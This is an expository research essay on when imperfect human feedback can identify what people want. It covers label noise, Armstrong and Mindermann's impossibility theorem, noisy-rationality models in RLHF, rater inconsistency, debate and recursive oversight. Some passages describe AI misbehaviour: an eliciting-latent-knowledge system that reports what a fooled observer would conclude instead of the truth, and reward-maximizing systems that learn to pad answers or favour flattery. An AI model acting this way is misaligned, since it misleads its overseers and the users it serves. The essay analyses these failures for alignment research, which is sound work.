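# What makes imperfect human feedback informative: the assumptions behind reward learning, debate, weak-to-strong generalization and recursive oversight

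## What it takes for mistaken feedback to be informative

Human feedback is any judgment by a person that developers use to train an AI system, such as a choice between two answers, a grade, or a verdict on which side won an argument. Developers use it when they cannot express what they want as a formula, as is normal for systems that converse, summarize or give advice. The people who supply it (raters) misread questions, get tired, share popular misconceptions and sometimes judge work they could not have done themselves.

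Some of the feedback is therefore wrong, and developers mostly do not know which part. It can still be informative, depending on the pattern in the mistakes and how much of that pattern the developer knows. For example, a thermometer that reads three degrees too high is as useful as a perfect one to anyone who knows about the error. Every proposal for training AI on human judgment contains an assumption about both, whether or not its proponents state it.

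### Feedback as a channel

Suppose each question has a right answer, meaning one that is factually correct or one that is better for the person the system is supposed to serve. A rater labels each question, and the right answer influences the label without fully determining it. Engineers call such a link a channel, as with a noisy telephone line. A $K \times K$ table of probabilities describes the channel for a question $x$ with $K$ possible answers. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) uses $T_{i,j}(x)$ for the probability that the rater gives label $j$ when the right answer is $i$. If the same table applies to every question, $K^2$ numbers describe all of the rater's errors. If the table changes from question to question, each of those numbers becomes a function over all possible questions, and the rater can go wrong in far more ways than anyone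 could list.

What could a developer learn from this channel with unlimited labels? Economists call this question identification. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of how econometricians use the word, Lewbel (2018) says roughly that a quantity is identified if we would know it once we knew the whole population the data come from. That standard is a little too strict for training AI, because two different answers may serve equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a more suitable version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They write $f(R)$ for the unlimited data that a reward function $R$ (a rule that scores outcomes) would generate, and $g(R)$ for whatever the developer wants to compute from $R$, such as the best course of action. The data suffice if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$.

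Feedback has the property of identifiability when an unlimited amount of it would single out the right answer, or narrow the possibilities to answers that are equally good for the purpose. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when people compare pairs of responses, their choices depend only on differences in value. Adding ten points to the value of every response would therefore leave all the choices unchanged. No number of comparisons could reveal the added points, but this gap is harmless because the best response stays the best.

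The number of labels needed is a separate question from identifiability, and a secondary one, because without identifiability no number of labels is enough. Even with identifiability, the number can be finite but impractical, as it can be in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suppose that at each step the expert acts well with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. A learner who knows $\eta$ and the noise distribution can recover the clean expert's behavior from recorded demonstrations. But the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, and 10% noise over a hundred steps multiplies it by tens of thousands.

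### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that do not

Suppose a rater judges whether summaries of medical studies report the findings correctly. The rater is right 70% of the time on ordinary summaries, but misunderstands relative risk and is wrong 70% of the time on summaries that depend on it. In both cases, repeated judgments of the same summary are independent. The developer, who doesn't know about the misunderstanding, collects many judgments of each summary and goes with the majority to be safer.

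| Judgments of the same summary | Majority right, ordinary summary | Majority right, relative-risk summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

On ordinary summaries the rater makes random errors, which vary between repeated judgments of the same question and average out. On relative-risk summaries the rater makes a systematic error, which recurs whenever the same kind of question comes up. Collecting more judgments then makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer, and after a hundred and one judgments the developer is almost sure of it.

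The two right-hand columns are mirror images. A developer who knew which summaries depended on relative risk, and how the rater judged them, could reverse the majority judgment on them and be right 98% of the time after 25 judgments. Labels from a rater who is wrong 70% of the time carry exactly as much information as labels from one who is right 70% of the time, but the developer doesn't know which way to read them.

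Real labelling mixes both kinds of error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and split the error in a label into three terms: one for the item, one for the annotator and one for the occasion. An ambiguous claim about coffee and depression may mislead everyone each time they see it. An annotator without medical knowledge may get a claim about vitamin D wrong on every attempt, while a colleague gets it right. A tired annotator may mislabel a claim about Venus that they labelled correctly an hour before. Asking the same person again removes only the occasion error. Asking other people may also reduce the annotator error if their weaknesses differ, but a majority vote will still contain any error they share.

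### Two worlds with the same labels

The developer cannot discover the misunderstanding from the labels alone, however many they collect or however cleverly they analyse them, and a single question is enough to prove this.

A developer asks a rater the same yes-or-no question $n$ times and knows nothing about the rater's errors. In one possible world the right answer is yes, and the rater gives it with probability 0.7. In another the right answer is no, and the rater wrongly says yes with probability 0.7. The chance of seeing exactly $k$ yeses is

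$$\binom{n}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{\,n-k}$$

in both worlds, for every $n$. Now take any procedure for turning labels into an answer, with or without an element of chance. Since the labels follow the same distribution in both worlds, the procedure outputs "yes" with the same probability $p$ in both. It errs with probability $1-p$ in the world where the answer is yes, and with probability $p$ in the world where it is no. These add up to one, so in at least one of the worlds the procedure is wrong half the time or more. Tossing a coin and throwing the labels away has the same worst case.

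The same argument applies to whole classes of questions. Let $S$ be a class that makes up a share $\alpha$ of all questions. In a second world, every right answer inside $S$ is reversed, the rater's accuracy there is 30% instead of 70%, and everything else is the same. The labels again have the same distribution in both worlds. Any answer a trained system gives to a question in $S$ is wrong in exactly one of the two worlds, so its error rates in the two worlds sum to at least $\alpha$, and one of them is at least $\alpha/2$. If $S$ covers a tenth of the questions, the error rate in the worse world is at least 5%, however many labels the developer collects. Labels on the other nine tenths do not help unless the developer assumes something that connects the rater's behaviour there to the rater's behaviour in $S$.

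Anahtarci (2026), in *NL-PAC*, proves a floor of this form for labels that come from a language model following written instructions. In the paper's content moderation example, an instruction to mark comments as toxic or safe doesn't mention sarcasm, so it doesn't settle how to label "That was a brilliant move, genius". If the labelling model applies the same reading whichever one the developer had in mind, more labels only establish the model's reading more precisely. The worst-case error is at least half the share of inputs on which two labels are both admissible. In a test on a small open model, Qwen 2.5-3B, one wording of a task gave a floor above zero and a paraphrase gave none, so the ambiguity seems to depend a good deal on phrasing. The test measured what that model treats as admissible, which may differ from what people would. Anahtarci also notes that a source of labels can be accurate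 on average and still be uninformative exactly where the candidate targets disagree.

Raters are often not wrong 70% of the time, as they are in the second world, but we can't learn this from the labels. Both worlds give every possible set of labels the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the labels don't change the odds between them. Someone who starts at nine to one in favour of the competent rater is still at nine to one after a million labels. Those starting odds are an assumption from outside the data, based on experience with raters, psychology or a guess, and some such assumption is always needed. Lewbel states the general rule that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment.

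The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that it would be unclear how to infer a person's values even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The table contains the person's mistakes along with their aims, and nothing in it marks which is which. An impossibility theorem for irrational agents formalizes this problem. A perfect model of the person yields a perfect imitation, mistakes included. Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought," because anyone who wants a system to do better than imitation needs a theory of the person's mistakes.

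Some assumptions rule out one of the two worlds by limiting the errors directly. When the noise in the expert's behaviour is unknown, Sriraman and colleagues assume that the clean expert always takes the same action in the same situation and that the noise puts a probability of at most $\rho$ on any single action. The right action then appears with probability at least $1-\eta$ and any given wrong one with probability at most $\eta\rho$, so the right action is the most likely one as long as $\eta(1+\rho) < 1$. If all the noise can fall on one wrong action ($\rho = 1$), this becomes the usual requirement that the expert be right more than half the time. Other assumptions link questions to each other. Error rates that vary freely between questions are unidentifiable, so Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix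 Estimation*, assume that similar questions have similar error rates.

A developer can also collect some labels that are known to be correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) allows ordinary labellers to make any kind of error, including correlated ones, provided that a more careful procedure re-labels a random sample drawn with known probabilities. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study how to choose among several weak sources of labels for training one stronger model. They construct two worlds with identical unlabelled data in which the same source helps the stronger model in one and harms it in the other, so unlabelled data alone cannot always show which source to use. A modest number of clean labels is enough to decide, and for the linear models they analyse, that number depends on how many sources there are and not on the size of the model.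 Both methods still assume that the clean labels are correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning* guarantees this by defining the truth as whatever label the careful procedure would assign. That seems fair for the wording of a survey answer, but it leaves the problem of getting correct labels unsolved for questions that no available expert can judge.

Even correct feedback can fail to produce an honest system. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and answers questions about it. People train it on situations simple enough for them to judge without error. A system that reports what it knows would pass this training, but so would one that predicts what a human observer would conclude from the camera picture, because the two give the same answers throughout. Their answers differ in a pair of cases like the one in the Alignment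 Research Center's *ELK prize results*, where the camera shows the same picture whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not establish how often training would fail. Mistakes by the raters favour the system that predicts human conclusions, because it reproduces the mistakes and so fits the training data better.

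### Four proposals for using imperfect feedback

In reward learning, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model, which scores responses, to many such choices. In the standard formula, which Liu and colleagues set out, a rater prefers response $A$ to response $B$ with probability $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if $A$ scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Developers then train the AI system to earn high scores. They hope to learn from the choices what people value and how strong their preferences are, which requires that people's choices depend on what they value roughly as the formula describes.

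In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and try to expose each other's errors. A human judge names the winner, and training rewards the winning system. The judge provides only this verdict, which proponents hope will be correct even on questions the judge could not have answered alone. Dung and Mai (2025) write in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that debate assumes that arguing for a truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood.

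Weak-to-strong generalization starts with a strong model that has already learned a great deal, typically by predicting text. A weaker supervisor, either a person or a smaller model standing in for one, labels examples, and developers train the strong model on these labels, including the wrong ones. They hope the labels will direct the strong model to a task it already partly knows how to do, so that it performs the task properly instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes. Dung and Mai report that the original experiments, by Collin Burns and colleagues in 2023, found that the strong models outperformed their supervisors on many tasks but not all.

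Recursive oversight splits a judgment that is too hard for a person into parts that a person can judge. In iterated distillation and amplification, a version proposed by Paul Christiano and co-workers in 2018, a person breaks a task into subtasks, AI assistants solve them, and developers train a new assistant to match what the person and the assistants achieved together. The new assistant then helps with harder tasks. The hope is that if people split the tasks and judge the small pieces, the results can be combined into a sound judgment of the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) observes that current protocols of this kind, including debate, assume a clear and correct human judgment on each subtask. When experts disagree about the subtasks too, splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how far this is true of AI alignment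 research.

### What to ask of an assumption about errors

Each proposal makes an assumption that rules out some of the worlds consistent with the same labels. We can evaluate that assumption by asking what it lets us infer, how anyone has tested it, and what fails without it. A good first example is the simplest assumption in the field, that a rater is right more often than wrong on every question.

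Assuming that the rater is right more often than wrong on each question rules out the case where the right answer is no but the rater mostly says yes. The majority of repeated, independent judgments then settles every yes-or-no question.

This assumption is hard to test because the labels it is supposed to interpret cannot confirm it. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 items on which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. The odds of error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, which in their fitted model corresponds to an error rate of roughly 35%, compared with 6% on the other items. Both rates are well below half, but they count only departures from the annotators' own consensus as errors. A mistake that all four annotators share therefore counts as the right answer, and shared mistakes are the ones that would break the assumption. A proper test needs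 questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the rater does not, and some reason to think that raters fail on those questions in the same way as on questions nobody can check.

How much the labels can guarantee depends on what the developer assumes about the rater's errors. With no restriction on the errors, labels are no more informative than a coin toss in the worst case. Suppose instead that the rater's usual answer is wrong on at most a tenth of the questions, but nobody knows which ones. A developer who follows the majority label will then be wrong on at most a tenth of them, and no analysis of the labels can guarantee a lower error rate.

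## Rater rationality: inferring what people want from what they choose

Reward learning infers people's values from their choices. A rater may pick response A over response B because A is better, or because A appeared first on the screen and the rater was tired. To infer what the rater values, the developer needs to know how the rater's values lead to choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized Christiano's worry about separating a person's aims from their mistakes as an impossibility theorem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that an observer who assumes nothing about how rational a person is can infer nothing about that person's values from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

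### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann use two functions to describe a person. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. The planner accounts for all of the person's skill, bias and error. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

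The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$ there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. So behaviour rules out no reward function. Using a result on corrupted rewards from Everitt and colleagues, the paper adds that whatever an AI system then does on the person's behalf, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes it at least half as bad as the worst thing the system could have done.

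Suppose someone plays chess every evening and usually loses. We would say that they want to win but aren't very good, though other explanations fit every move equally well.

| Reading | What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To win | Aims at the goal, looks a few moves ahead, blunders |
| Indifferent | Nothing; every outcome is worth 0 | Makes these moves whatever the goal |
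| Greedy | To make exactly these moves | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid exactly these moves | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed | To lose | Aims at the opposite of the goal, with the same blunders |

Armstrong and Mindermann call three pairs degenerate: the indifferent reading $(p_\pi, 0)$, the greedy reading $(p_g, R_\pi)$ and the anti-greedy reading $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. The planner $p_\pi$ always returns $\pi$, $p_g$ maximizes immediate reward, and $R_\pi$ is 1 for the action the person actually takes and 0 for any other. A minus sign in front of a planner means that it treats every reward as its negative, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The reversed reading negates both the planner and the reward of the ordinary reading. If $(\dot p, \dot R)$ is the true pair, $(-\dot p, -\dot R)$ produces the same behaviour because the two minus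 signs cancel.

### Why simplicity does not exclude the absurd readings

Most of these readings look silly. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that we can't rule them out by preferring simpler explanations, though that usually works when any explanation can be made to fit the data.

They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. We can get the policy $\pi$ from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, which takes a very short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. But a program for $\pi$ also gives us each of the degenerate pairs after a few extra lines. The greedy pair, for example, needs a loop that finds the largest reward and a check on whether an action matches $\pi$. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the lowest possible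 complexity. The program for the reversed pair is longer than the program for the true pair by only two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

The reading we would endorse probably takes much longer to describe. It has to include, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts what a buyer will pay, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree across cultures about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their own minds, which suggests that behaviour doesn't contain the information needed to settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture, and the argument about the reversed pair doesn't depend on it.

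One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the true pair could have the one-character program "0" and everything else could be enormously long. The paper concedes this. Its result covers languages in which the basic steps, such as taking a maximum or flipping a sign, are short, and it acknowledges that nobody has a settled account of which languages are reasonable. The concession seems less damaging than it sounds, because designing a language that makes the right answer short requires already knowing something about that answer. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. An appendix counts running time as well as length, and the degenerate pairs still come out as simple, though two of the three need a planner that can read the source code of the reward.

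The more serious objection is that the proof allows any planner, including ones no psychologist would propose, such as a mind that ignores its own goals or reliably pursues their opposite. If we consider only planners that are more likely to choose better options, all the absurd readings of the chess player disappear except the greedy one, and assuming that people care more about results than about particular moves would exclude that one too. This is correct, and Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, but each restriction is an assumption that no observation of the person could have supplied. They call such assumptions normative because they are judgments about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals a person is likely to have. People often agree when they guess each other's wishes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

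Examining how a person makes decisions might replace some of these assumptions. In one example, a poker player calls a bet with a very strong hand. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want her opponent to win and expect him to because he seems confident. A printout of her decision procedure would show which explanation is right, but only to a reader who knew what its variables stood for.

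### The assumption that practice makes

Reward learning in practice fixes the planner. The standard formula for a rater's choices, written out in full with a number $\beta$ that the simplest version sets to 1, is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(a) - r(b))\big).$$

In this model, called noisy rationality, the rater is more likely to pick the better option when the difference in value is larger. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the rater picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the rater chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the rater almost always picks the better option. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive rules out the reversed reading, and letting choices depend only on $r$ rules out the indifferent one.

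Solving for the difference in value gives

$$\beta\,(r(a) - r(b)) = \ln \frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If 73% of raters' choices favour $a$, the scaled difference is $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 0.99$. At 62%, it is about 0.5.

Developers can test the noisy-rationality formula against raters' choices. Scaled differences in $r$ add up, so if raters choose $a$ over $b$ 73% of the time and $b$ over $c$ 73% of the time, they should choose $a$ over $c$ about 88% of the time. If they choose $a$ over $c$ only 60% of the time, the formula is wrong for these raters. Passing the test, however, would not show that $r$ is what people value.

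We cannot infer $\beta$ and the difference in value separately from the 73%. The data fit $\beta = 1$ with a difference of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$ with a difference of 10 equally well. In general, multiplying every value by a constant and dividing $\beta$ by the same constant leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This is mostly harmless. The best response stays the best, and in the usual training method, which rewards high scores but penalizes drift from the original model, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.

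It stops being harmless when reliability varies between topics. Suppose a rater is careful about arithmetic ($\beta = 2$) and inconsistent about style ($\beta = 0.5$), but values a one-point improvement in either equally. When two answers differ by one point, the rater will choose the one with better arithmetic 88% of the time and the one with better style 62% of the time. A developer who assumes $\beta = 1$ for both will infer differences of 2 and 0.5 points, and conclude that the rater cares four times as much about arithmetic.

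A consistent bias causes a different problem. Suppose raters favor longer answers, so that each extra hundred words adds 0.5 to the scaled difference regardless of quality. Between two equally good answers, they pick the one that is a hundred words longer 62% of the time. A reward model that scores quality plus half a point per hundred words fits these choices perfectly, and the choices also pass the additivity check. Under this model, an answer that is one point worse gets the same score if it is two hundred words longer, so a system trained to maximize the score will learn to pad its answers.

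A small bias in raters' choices can greatly change the trained system's behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose working conditions push some of their choices in one direction. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing a comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the share of labels favouring that answer rises from 50% to 53%. The fitted difference in reward is then about 0.12. Under their formula for the fully trained system, the odds of the favoured answer rise by a factor of $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drift. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds more than triple.

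A taste for flattery seems to be a real example. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views. Whether this is an error depends on what we think the raters want. Perhaps they enjoy agreement and would stand by the choice, or perhaps they would be annoyed to learn why they made it. The choices are the same whether the taste is put in the reward or in the planner, so the developer has to decide where it belongs on other grounds.

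### What remains open when the formula is right

The mathematics of these ambiguities is most developed for inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers rewards by watching someone act over many steps instead of asking for comparisons. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the three models of behaviour that the field commonly uses. In the first, people always act optimally. In the second, called Boltzmann-rational, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value, which is noisy rationality applied to actions. In the third, maximal causal entropy, people maximize reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. For each model, the paper examines what would remain unknown about the reward even with unlimited data, and how far a real person may depart from the model before the inferred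 reward is wrong.

| Assumed model | What unlimited data leaves open | Departures that still give the right ranking of all policies | Departures that still give the right best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions best | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Shaping and redistribution | A wrong $\beta$ | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often |
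| Maximal causal entropy | Shaping and redistribution | A wrong weight on unpredictability | No simple description |

Shaping assigns each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, which is added to the reward on entering $s$ and subtracted on leaving it. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ therefore changes the reward by $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action and keeps its average the same. Neither changes which course of action is better, so the ambiguity left by the Boltzmann-rational model is harmless when the model is true. Skalse and colleagues had already found that the ambiguity left by pairwise comparisons is similarly harmless.

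Someone who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about what they want than someone who always takes the best action. Perfect choices show only which action is best, but if a person takes the second-best action a third of the time, we can also infer that the two are close in value. This inference works only because people make fewer mistakes when the difference in value is larger.

The guarantee also holds only in the environment where the system learned the reward. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies in the same order, to 1, for a reward and its opposite. Among the rewards that fit a person's behaviour perfectly in one environment, some pairs are at distance 1 in any environment where actions have even slightly different effects. The same happens if the system later applies a different discount factor.

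### Which departures lead to wrong rewards

The most encouraging result, in the last column of the table, is that a system that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find the best policy if people choose the best option more often than any other, however irregular their other choices are. To rank all the policies correctly, though, its model of how people choose must be right about everything except $\beta$.

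Getting the person's patience wrong is especially damaging. Suppose a snack now is worth 10 to someone and a proper meal is worth 12, but the meal takes an hour and they value anything an hour away at 70% of its worth. The meal then feels like 8.4, so they usually take the snack. A system designed with a figure of 95% instead of 70% infers from their choices that the meal is worth about 8.8. If it could serve either one immediately, it would serve the snack, even though the person would prefer the meal.

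That is a large mistake about patience, but small ones can also do serious harm. Skalse and Abate prove that for any error in the assumed discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions, however small, there are people whose inferred reward would be at least about halfway to the opposite of their true one. This can happen because the shaping credits no longer cancel if the person discounts at $\gamma_1$ and the system assumes $\gamma_2$. Each later situation then leaves a residue proportional to $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\Phi(s)$. Since the behaviour puts no limit on $\Phi$, the residue can be as large as we like even when the gap between the discount factors is tiny.

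They also show that no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward is safe against every kind of small error in the observed behaviour. Their proof relies on cases they expect to be unusual, in which people are almost indifferent between all outcomes and a slight disturbance can push their behaviour either way. The result should therefore worry developers less if they consider only people with definite preferences.

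*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. The pessimistic one is that a system can be badly wrong about what someone wants even when its model of their behaviour is nearly correct. For any finite record of behaviour in which actions can vary continuously, and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a possible person who differs from the assumed model by less than $\varepsilon$ in every situation and for whom every recorded action was the most likely one. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for this person is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The construction changes the probabilities of exactly those actions that are in the record, and Hong and colleagues point out that real people are unlikely to differ from the model in this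 way.

The optimistic answer needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something keeps rising, an action that has begun to lose favour never regains it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi\big)\right],$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the parameters of the true and inferred rewards, $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds, and the right-hand side averages the divergence between the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ and the assumed model $\tilde\pi$. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound on the error in the reward. In small grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, with simulated biases and with recorded human play, the authors found that small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the reward.

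Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can have similar parameters but recommend very different behaviour, that a single best-fitting reward rarely exists, and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem where it fails. The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because assuming a single best-fitting reward excludes the unlimited shaping credits behind the negative results. How much a slightly wrong model matters therefore depends on how tightly the developer restricts the candidate rewards, and that restriction is another assumption about the person.

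Experiments suggest that knowing what kind of error people make matters more than knowing its exact size. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), simulated people with various biases and compared a system that knew the bias with one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The second system's inferences were much worse, both in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving task. A system that knew the type of bias (for example, that a person is short-sighted) but misjudged its strength often still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

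### Overestimating how rational people are

Developers often leave $\beta$ at 1 without much thought. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that overestimating $\beta$ does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a rater mistakenly picks an option worth two points less than the alternative. The true reward gives this choice a probability of 27% if the assumed $\beta$ is 0.5, 12% if it is 1, and about 1 in 22,000 if it is 5. In the last case, the system will replace the true reward with almost any other that makes the mistake look deliberate. The probability that the true reward assigns to a mistake shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises.

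Setting $\beta$ too high is dangerous when something else fixes the scale of $r$. If the scale were free, an excessive $\beta$ would only make the inferred rewards smaller, because $\beta$ and the scale of $r$ are inseparable. Ghosal and colleagues fix the scale by choosing among a thousand candidate rewards whose sizes are given in advance. The scale is also fixed when, for example, a system combines comparisons with demonstrations and assumes that people are equally reliable at both.

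Their remedy is to measure $\beta$ directly. They tell a person which coloured squares in a grid world are worth visiting, then see how well the person's feedback serves that goal. In simulation, four assigned goals with five answers each were enough for the system to learn nearly as well as one that knew the true $\beta$. Fitting $\beta$ also helped when the simulated people had systematic biases, and in a study with real participants. The method still assumes that people are as reliable about their own values as about goals an experimenter assigns, which is more plausible for coloured squares than for political advice.

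### Whether raters have stable preferences at all

All of this assumes that some $r$ lies behind the choices. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on two public datasets in which the same people rated similar material more than once. PRISM contains ratings of AI responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if the same annotator scored similar items at least 15 points apart.

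In PRISM this was true of 136 of 683 pairs (20%), and in PluriHarms of 240 of 673 (36%). The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because four of the seven prompt pairs behind it differed in meaning, so some of the gaps may be reasonable. For the other three pairs, which did match in meaning, 71% of ratings agreed to within 15 points and 17% differed by more than 30. One annotator scored two descriptions of the same dangerous interference with a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

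The study then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the annotator had rated the same exchange more than once. It classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning the annotator had no opinion to report. For example, one annotator rated the same greeting and polite reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. It classed another 14 as preferences that the annotator made up on the spot, depending on what came to mind. These proportions apply only to cases picked for inconsistency, and sorting them took some judgment.

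Noisy rationality can account for a non-attitude quite easily. If a rater doesn't care, the difference in value is zero and the choices split evenly, which uses up labels but does not bias the reward. The formula works less well when inconsistent raters lean in one direction, as they did in PluriHarms. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than less consistent annotators did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

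This shows that the verdicts depend heavily on which raters the developer counts, but not that the new verdicts are better. Part of the pattern might come from the rating scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Age, politics, personality and similar traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it in advance. The harm labels were ratings of single prompts, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. The paper leaves open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

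### Adjusting for bias one comparison at a time

If some choices are less trustworthy than others, a developer could give each its own $\beta$. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model how likely it is that a given choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. They turn this probability $D$ into

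$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big),$$

where $\theta$ sets the level of suspicion at which a choice starts to lose influence and $k$ sets how abruptly it does so. A suspicious choice gets a $\beta$ near 0 and hardly affects the reward model.

This adjustment was tested on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, and each question had a sound answer and a biased one. The labels came from simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained on these labels with the adjustment gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model before training. When $\beta$ was instead fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, the figure was about 1.8% in each case.

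The formula implies that every fixed value of $\beta$ fails. Suppose the sound answer has one label in its favour and three against, and let $d$ be its learned advantage. Training maximizes $\ln\sigma(\beta_s d) + 3\ln\sigma(-\beta_b d)$, where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_b$ are the weights on the sound and biased choices. The slope at $d = 0$ is $(\beta_s - 3\beta_b)/2$, so the sound answer wins only if its label has more than three times the weight of a biased one. If the weights are equal, the majority wins for every $\beta$, because a single $\beta$ only changes the scale of $d$.

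The extra information therefore comes from the language model that does the judging. For the 21 kinds of bias that it recognized more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four where it did little better than chance, accuracy rose by one point at most. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct for the kinds that the judge tended to get backwards. Their method replaces the assumption that raters are equally reliable everywhere with the assumption that a model can recognize where they are less reliable. That is plausible for textbook fallacies, where we know the right answer, but much less certain for flattery or taste. They acknowledge that letting a model overrule what people chose risks paternalism.

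No one yet knows whether tired or distressed raters shift their preferences in a consistent direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but report no data. One of their five predictions is that the longer raters have worked with disturbing material, the more they will favour unconditional reassurance. Testing this requires records that only AI companies and their contractors hold. Their planned pilot would use 200 prompts to compare three training stages of one open model. It could show that the model's emotional style changes between stages, but not that the raters' condition caused the change.

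### What roughly rational choices still reveal

Suppose we drop the exact formula and assume only that people choose the better of two responses more than half the time. Majority choices would still rank every compared pair correctly, but they would no longer tell us how much better one response is than another. We would know that $a$ is better than $b$ and $b$ is better than $c$, but not whether getting $b$ for certain is better than an even chance of $a$ or $c$. A system that acts under uncertainty has to make such trade-offs constantly.

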